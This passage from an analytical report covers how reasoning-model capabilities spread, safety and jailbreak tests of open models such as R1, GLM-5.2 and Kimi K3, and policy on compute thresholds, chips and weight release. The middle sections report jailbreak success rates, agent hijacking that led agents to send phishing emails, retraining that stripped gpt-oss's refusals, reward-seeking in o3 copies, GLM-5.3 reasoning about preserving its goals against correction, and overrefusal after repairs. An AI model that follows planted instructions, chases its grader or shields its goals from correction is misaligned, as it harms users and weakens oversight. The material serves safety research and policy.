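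Hiding the chain of thought did not protect o1 for long. Huang and colleagues obtained long solutions from it within about ten weeks of its announcement. Two months after that, DeepSeek matched it by a different method with R1, a model with visible reasoning that was available to everyone. Since then, a closed laboratory that hides its model's reasoning protects only that model's lead over the best open-weight one.

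Recent releases don't yet show a slowdown. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 and matched it, and Fable 5.1 was the closed model that introduced Anthropic's newest protection. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro partly on text collected earlier, so the effect of the new defences could take months to appear. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which pressure caused it.

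### US developers and Chinese models

US developers also borrow from Chinese labs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Earlier, the research projects TinyZero, s1 and OpenThoughts all trained Alibaba's Qwen models. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from Z.ai and fine-tuned it largely on reasoning generated by a version of R1. Meta's scaling study took its update rule from MiniMax.

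These developers used weights and papers that the Chinese companies had published for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. SCSP says the key distinction is whether distillation is authorised, since distillation itself is a standard technique. The US agencies make this distinction slightly less clear because their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released to everyone.

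Copying from Claude is also easier to stop than building on Qwen, because Anthropic can ban an account but Alibaba can't take back a downloaded model. If Anthropic is right about Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, a US company that builds on one of those models gets some of Claude's reasoning through Alibaba, without querying Claude. Better defences at Anthropic wouldn't affect copies of those models that people have already downloaded.

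### Matched runs with and without a closed teacher

A controlled experiment could measure how much a closed teacher adds. Researchers would train several copies of one base model with the same problems and the same total compute:

- One copy would learn from a closed model, which would write reasoning, create tasks and grade answers.
- Another would get the same help from the best open-weight model.
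- A third would use only its own answers and automatic checks.

The researchers would then test all three on new, private tasks and work out how much extra compute the second and third copies needed to match the first. They could infer little about time from a difference in scores alone. The base model should be fully open so that the team could search its pretraining text for answers by closed models. The team would also need to use several random seeds because single runs are noisy.

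Muennighoff and colleagues ran a very small version of the first comparison. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same 1,000 questions, once with solutions from Google's closed Gemini model and once with solutions from R1. The version trained on R1's solutions solved two more AIME 2024 problems. That difference is too small to show which model was the better teacher, but it gives no sign that Gemini was needed. However, R1 was close to the frontier in mathematics at the time. The result could be quite different for agent tasks in 2026, where open-weight models are further behind.

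A larger version of the experiment is affordable. Training three copies at the scale of INTELLECT-3, which took up to 740,000 GPU-hours including trial runs, would cost about $4.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, plus fees for using the teacher models. Getting permission is harder. Huang and colleagues kept their training set private because of OpenAI's terms of use, and a university that wanted to use a closed teacher at scale would probably need the consent of the model's owner. The closed laboratories could run the experiment themselves. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report omits the scores and the training set-up.

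## Safety tests of open reasoning models

The groups that repeated R1's reinforcement learning in early 2025 rewarded correct answers and sometimes tidy formatting, so this training did not teach the models which requests to decline. Developers usually teach that separately, by training a model to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or self-harm. Testers check whether a model refuses by sending it harmful requests, some worded plainly and some inside a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around the refusal. These tests show how far safeguards have spread along with reasoning ability.

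### DeepSeek's safety report

DeepSeek trained R1 for safety in the last 400 steps of the final training stage. Its researchers collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model on the labels. This model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary.

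The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* uses test results from April 2025, so it must have been written after the model's release. Its main test has 1,120 questions in 28 categories, from discrimination to cybercrime, with 20 questions per category in each of Chinese and English. GPT-4o judged each response as safe, unsafe or a bare rejection. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232. The table gives percentages of all responses.

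| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

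DeepSeek's online service has a filter, called risk control, that compares each query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange against written safety standards and can have the answer withdrawn. The downloadable weights don't include this filter. Without an added filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the jailbroken questions, compared with 4.3 percent for the official service.

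DeepSeek's researchers write that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of those questions, the highest rate of the six models. The comparison with closed models is a little unfair to R1 because their scores include any filters their developers run, so it can't show how much of o1's safety score comes from the model itself.

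R1 did worst on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where its safety score without the filter was 35.0 percent. Hiding the chain of thought raised the score to 58.0 percent, so some of the unsafe material was only in the reasoning. The researchers also attribute the low score partly to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which are much less worrying than requests about weapons.

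### Outside tests of R1

Eleven days after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that all 50 of their jailbreak prompts had worked on it, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty prompts is a small sample, so a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of about 94 percent. DeepSeek's figure of 85.9 percent, from a different set of jailbreaks, suggests the result was not a fluke.

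In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta and Ugarte (2025) ran 1,260 generated test prompts and judged 12 percent of the R1 responses unsafe, compared with 1.2 percent for a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The "R1" they tested was the 70-billion-parameter version, which is a distilled Llama model and not R1 itself.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested reasoning models, including the May 2025 update of R1, with 120 plain harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks. R1 complied with 30.0 percent of the plain requests and 39.6 percent of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3 complied with 5.8 percent of the plain requests and none of the jailbreaks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller open-weight model from Microsoft, complied with 7.5 percent and 2.1 percent, respectively. An open-weight reasoning model, used as released, can evidently refuse harmful requests nearly as well as a closed one, so R1's weakness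 probably came more from how DeepSeek trained it than from its being open or a reasoning model.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same updated R1 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

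The announcement is openly partisan and quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but its result points in the same direction as DeepSeek's own figures. The percentage depends heavily on the attack used, and was 39.6 percent with one attack and 94 percent with another on the same model.

Researchers disagree about whether R1 is less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that it is substantially less safe, and finds that R1 can write jailbreaks that work on other companies' models. But in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused about 68 percent of risky questions and V3 about 60 percent. In DeepSeek's test across 50 languages, the two models scored almost the same.

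DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, V3-Base, with different data and rewards. Even a consistent safety gap between them therefore wouldn't show what reasoning training does to safety.

### What reasoning training does to refusals

A proper test compares one model before and after reasoning training. *Safety Tax* (2025) did this with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that the s1 team had fine-tuned on 1,000 of R1's solutions. The model's harmfulness score, where higher is worse, rose from 16.7 before the fine-tuning to 60.4 after it, although the s1 team had not intended to make the model more harmful.

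*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) discusses two explanations for why reasoning models fail to refuse harmful requests. Earlier experiments on ordinary models found that even harmless fine-tuning changes the parts of a network that refusals depend on, so the model partly forgets its safety training. Reasoning models can also talk themselves out of refusing in their chain of thought, which the paper calls self-jailbreaking.

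Reinforcement learning seems to damage safety less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that RLVR improved mathematics and coding while leaving measures of harmfulness almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning reliably made them worse. The results were similar for two reinforcement learning algorithms and for models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The paper's theoretical explanation relies on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the last term in the GRPO formula. It also assumes that the reward is largely unrelated to unsafe text, as it is when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

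That assurance covers only part of the open work. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team dropped the drift penalty, and several groups started from base models, which have no refusal training to preserve. Distillation is the cheapest way to obtain a reasoning model, but it weakened refusals the most in these experiments. A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on someone else's mathematics solutions will probably need to repeat the safety training.

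### Repairing the refusals

Repeating safety training can take little compute. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that it took 90 minutes on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter distilled model. Its side effects are a harder problem. *Safety Tax* found that safety training made a reasoning model safer again but lowered its reasoning scores.

Repaired models may also refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two repair methods on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Both made it refuse every harmful request that appeared openly in a long text, but they worked less reliably when the model had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments. Both also raised the share of harmless requests it refused, from 1.6 percent to 41.2 percent with one method and 36.4 percent with the other.

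Reinforcement learning may also be the better way to repair a model's safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that it improved safety more, and more consistently, than supervised fine-tuning, which could harm reasoning if the examples were poor. In the most ambitious attempt so far, *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues repaired models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to R1 itself.

Their method begins with a short round of fine-tuning on 100 harmful prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request before answering. GRPO follows, with GPT-4o grading each response on four questions:

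- Does the reasoning assess whether the request is harmful?
- Are both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content?
- Do the reasoning and the answer agree?
- Does the answer offer something useful, such as safe advice?

The training also includes mathematics, coding and general problems, and a correction step protects performance on them. At each update, the system computes one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If their inner product is negative, an update that improves safety would make reasoning worse, so the system replaces $g_s$ with

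$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Suppose $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so the correction removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning, leaving $(0, 2)$. The protection is exact only for very small updates, but Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that larger updates can cause.

The table shows their results for three of DeepSeek's distilled models. The safety column averages eight scores, and the general column averages scores on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. All figures are percentages.

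| Model | Safety, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.3 → 73.8 |

(For the 14-billion model's starting safety, the paper prints 65.8, but the eight scores it lists average 60.8.)

These are large safety gains with little change in average ability. But the claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is overstated, because the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The version of that model that achieved these safety scores also wrongly refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 4.7 percent before the repair. Adding such requests to the training reduced the rate to 22.3 percent but lowered safety by about 3 points on two of the tests. That is a better compromise than most rival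 methods achieved, but many users would find the remaining refusals irritating.

The team trained R1 itself for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend processors. The share of safe answers on a test of harmful requests rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and the share of responses whose reasoning passed the test rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent. R1's general knowledge score dropped by about a point. The main results for R1 don't include jailbreaks, where DeepSeek had found it weakest, so they don't show whether the method fixed that weakness.

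### Training the safeguards away

A repair also protects only the users who keep it. A company that runs a model as a service can monitor and block requests, ban users, improve its filters after an attack and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The published weights keep the model's refusal training, but anyone who can run the model can also train it further, which can undo that training.

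Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first used additional reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

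They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, some written with outside experts. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the estimated score of human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

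Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking exercises improved the model only slightly on harder exercises it had not seen. In simulated networks, it never succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which the training did little to fix.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, that threshold means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company had an interest in a result that allowed the release, but the test was much tougher than the usual one, which counts refusals by the unmodified model. Wallace and colleagues admit that they didn't retrain the open-weight models they used for comparison, and so underestimated the danger of those models.

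Part of the case for release was that comparable open-weight models already existed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this argument alone is flawed, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

### Government tests of the 2026 models

In some tests, later open-weight models refuse more malicious requests than R1 did. In July 2026, CAISI ran the weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, a clear improvement over DeepSeek's 2025 models.

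The results were worse when the purpose was less obvious. GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker.

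Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent hacking attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI, but the model's ability limited how far those attempts got. It earned 32 percent of the available marks on a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser component, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. However, it never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that asking again was enough to overcome the refusals.

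These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. CAISI didn't remove the models' refusals before testing, and AISI didn't try to improve the models' performance for its tests, although OpenAI had done so with gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss couldn't break into simulated networks, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack.

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability instead of training it to withhold that ability. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. Yet AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, although neither completed AISI's hardest one. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how well K3.1 Pro would have done without the removal. General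 coding skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, may account for much of the model's hacking ability. If Moonshot built the model on K3's existing base, as Maier describes, the removal may have affected only the later training.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This is another reason for caution about filtering pretraining data, though removing half of the material is a weak test and stricter filtering could work better.

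### Side effects of the reward

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, but reinforcement learning may cause a problem that can appear even when the request is harmless. The small model in the Logic-RL experiments found ways around a formatting rule. A more capable model might learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, tested copies of o3 from successive points in a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The researchers taught each copy that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and that its users or developers preferred another, then observed which it chose. Copies from later in the run followed the grader more often. Differences in data or starting model can't explain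 the trend, because all the copies came from the same run. But the study covers only one run of one model, and because that run had no safety training, the released o3 may behave differently.

In October 2026, Apollo Research described a related behaviour in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Without prompting, Z.ai's model occasionally reasoned that its actions during training would influence later models. It appeared to be trying to preserve goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them from correction. The behaviour was rare, and a chain of thought may not accurately explain why a model acts as it does, but the finding gives developers a specific behaviour to test for.

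Neither result suggests that open models are more prone to this than closed ones. Both kinds of model use the same method, so everyone who adopts it takes on the same risk, including groups with no staff to look for it.

### What open models let researchers study

Apollo could find this habit by reading GLM-5.3's reasoning. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing the same habit in o3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* likewise studies chains of thought that R1 shows in full.

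Other safety work requires access to a model's weights. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse. This helped locate where refusals fail and select examples for repairing them. Sun and colleagues could retrain R1 because DeepSeek had released it, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without relying on Z.ai's servers. AISI also uses open weights in its own safety research, though it warns about their irreversible risks.

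Training models to reason safely, a common repair, could make the chain of thought less useful for such research. R1's safety reward scored the reasoning as well as the answer, and so does the method of Sun and colleagues. A model trained this way may stop planning anything harmful, or it may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI cited a similar concern as a reason for not training acceptable behaviour into o1's chain of thought. Either outcome could raise a model's score for safe reasoning, so R1's rise from 38 to 73 percent doesn't show which one occurred.

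Højmark's experiment required copies of o3 that only OpenAI had. Outsiders could try the same design on the saved copies of Olmo 3, though Olmo 3 was trained with much less reinforcement learning, which might not produce the same habit.

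## What fast reproduction means for oversight

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading has to act before the weights are public. It can set rules for large training runs, restrict access to chips, limit access to closed models, encourage secrecy about methods or regulate releases. Each of these measures depends on something being scarce, and the reproductions of R1 show what was scarce in practice.

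### How GPT-3 spread

The best-documented earlier case is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) uses case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models to trace how GPT-3's capabilities spread. DeepMind had a better model within 7 months, but it took 23 months for an openly released model, Meta's OPT-175B, to match GPT-3.

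Cottier concludes that computing power held other groups back most, followed by engineering experience. Data and methods were minor obstacles, because text was cheap to collect and most of the ideas were public. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, and that trial runs and failures brought the totals to $49 million and $6 million. The final run was therefore about a quarter of the computing cost in both cases. If the same were true of R1's reasoning stages, DeepSeek's $294,000 would correspond to a total of a little over $1 million.

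DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they didn't know how useful such a model would be, and publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the spread of similar models. OpenAI gave its rivals the same kind of knowledge when it announced o1, even though it kept the method secret.

Reasoning spread in about four months, compared with 23 for GPT-3, probably mainly because it cost little to add to base models that several companies already owned. Cottier found little sign that rivals had arrived at GPT-3 independently. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have needed about six more months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18. DeepSeek and Moonshot reported similar methods on the same day, which looks much more like independent discovery.

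### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a general account of why capabilities spread. They write a model's performance $p$ as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),$$

where $i$ is the money spent on computing for training, $f_h$ converts money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better methods improve $f_a$. Improvements in either have two effects. A given performance becomes cheaper, so more groups can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys higher performance, so the leaders move ahead too (the performance effect).

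Suppose that everyone's efficiency rises $g$-fold a year and that a follower spends $1/r$ as much as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present performance after

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years and that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months. Together these make $g$ about 3.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would stay about 22 months behind as both improved.

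The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models by most measures, although Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If falling costs alone explained a six-month lag despite a tenfold difference in budget, training costs would have to fall 100-fold a year. The difference in spending per model may be smaller, because a company's total spending is a poor guide to what it spends on one model. Even so, falling costs alone probably can't explain such short lags. Followers also benefit from published recipes, downloadable weights and copying from closed models, which this calculation leaves out.

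Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, where leaders close to the highest useful score gain little from further efficiency while others keep catching up. School mathematics contests have such a ceiling, which is one reason a capability measured on AIME spread so evenly.

### The falling price of use

The cost of running a model, which matters to its users, has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

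The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors arrive. At the early rate, the price drops nearly ninefold in six months ($\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$), so by the time open-weight models catch up, the ability is often cheap enough to use in bulk.

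The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This is the performance effect from the customer's side, but it doesn't help with misuse. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can afford more attempts can expect more successes.

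### R1 and the compute thresholds

Several laws use the number of operations in training to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses a systemic risk.

R1 falls below both. Pretraining its base model took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The reasoning stages used 512 processors for about 278 hours. Even if every processor had run at its full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the total would have been

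$$512 \times 278 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \approx 5 \times 10^{23}.$$

The table applies the same upper limit to two other projects.

| Training | Operations | Share of $10^{25}$ | Share of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, pretraining | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 33% | 3.3% |
| R1, reasoning stages | at most $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 5% | 0.5% |
| R1, total | at most $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 38% | 3.8% |
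| INTELLECT-3, without its base model | at most $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 26% | 2.6% |
| s1, fine-tuning only | at most $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |

DeepSeek could have done more than ten times as much reinforcement learning without crossing even the lower threshold. A threshold can't detect distillation unless it also includes the computing used to train the student's base model or the teacher.

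Counting the base model's training compute creates a different problem, because a student who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for an afternoon would exceed the compute threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this with a rule of thumb that someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A group that repeated R1's reasoning stages on V3-Base would have used at most 15 percent of that compute.

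A disclosure from Anthropic in December weakens a reasonable defence of the thresholds, which is that they were meant for leaders and R1 was a follower. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, so a law that covers those models could still give early warning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares ways of tracking progress at leading laboratories. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises his statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

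"Most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. In a LessWrong thread by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir_Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with Fable and Mythos being above the line. A law that imposes duties on a company once it has trained one such model could therefore still cover Anthropic, but it could miss a competitor that reached the same ability with several smaller runs.

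Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of $10^{25}$ operations since June. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect the company more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more leading models, but still not R1. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. If language models gained efficiency only as fast as image recognition did, R1's result would take about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations two years later.

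### Measuring ability instead of computing power

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. This loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, but not what reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable.

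| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI built them on the same base model or very similar ones, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1.

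Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved slightly less than its smaller ones, though he calls this evidence preliminary. The cap could do more harm by helping capabilities spread. Outsiders have reproduced reinforcement learning on a modest base model more cheaply than any other part of the process, so the cap would direct the leading laboratories' effort towards methods that others can copy.

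Kaplan would combine loss with scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. This combination suits reasoning models better than any single number. It works less well for developers who follow with open-weight models, because outsiders can usually test those models thoroughly only after the weights are public and can't be recalled.

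### Chips and remote access

Limits on chips would have had to be extremely strict to prevent R1's reasoning training, which used 512 processors for less than twelve days. NVIDIA had designed those processors for the Chinese market. INTELLECT-2 showed that machines scattered around the world can do most of the computation for reinforcement learning.

Chips matter more for finding new methods, pretraining larger models and serving many users than for reproducing published methods. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need so much of it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. Meta's scaling study, for instance, used nearly three times the GPU-hours of R1's final runs. A country short of chips could reproduce a published method and still find it hard to discover new ones.

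Chinese developers could previously avoid import restrictions by renting NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in data centres abroad.

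That would matter even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If a developer releases models $T$ months apart, and each is $L$ months behind the frontier at release, its average lag is $L + T/2$. With $L$ at three months, doubling $T$ from six months to twelve raises the average lag from six months to nine. Less computing power would probably increase $L$ too, although other developers might release models in between. The forecast is weak evidence of what the rule will do, because it concerns a complete loss of access and Moonshot has an interest in how people judge the rule.

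### Queries and secrecy

Closed laboratories can also restrict who queries their models. This reduces new copying, but it can't remove reasoning others have already collected or open-weight teachers that anyone can download. These restrictions probably matter more for agent tasks than for mathematics, where open-weight teachers are already good.

Developers can slow others down by keeping their methods secret, without any new law. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a similar model, by nine months. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. He also recommends that developers avoid releasing large new datasets, because data, tools and smaller models can each help others build the main model. The open problem sets and reasoning collections of 2025 helped others build reasoning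 models in this way.

Secrecy about o1 held back well-equipped competitors by only a few months. Secrecy can also hinder oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

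The redactions may still be reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help others do the same. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to share such information either publicly or with selected government bodies. Sharing it only with government bodies would let officials judge the evidence without revealing the methods to rivals, but it would allow less public scrutiny.

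### Rules on releasing weights

One of three competing positions is that developers should give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Pilz and colleagues favour this because publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. The case is strongest for a frontier model, since releasing its weights would eliminate the whole delay between the leading developer and everyone else.

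Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can examine an open model far more closely than a closed one. Researchers studying downloadable models found that Qwen had memorised test questions, that GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training, and that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Competition is another argument for openness. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the leading US laboratories to do well anyway and wants the United States to enable open alternatives to Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

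The third position is to accept that capabilities will spread and concentrate on preparing for it. This can be combined with restriction, because any delay gives defenders more time.

US proposals have begun to address the release of models. The newsletter Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not yet law, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Because nobody can recall published weights, it makes sense to require stronger evidence of safety for open-weight models, including tests in which experts try to retrain the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

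US rules that applied only to US developers would have limited effect. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the leading US one is about three months behind them. Restricting Amazon Ergo, Nemotron and Olmo would do little to limit an attacker who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would deprive researchers of the releases with the most complete data and code. A rule based on how much more capable a new model is than those already available would avoid much of this loss. It would also need an absolute limit on capability, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous model.

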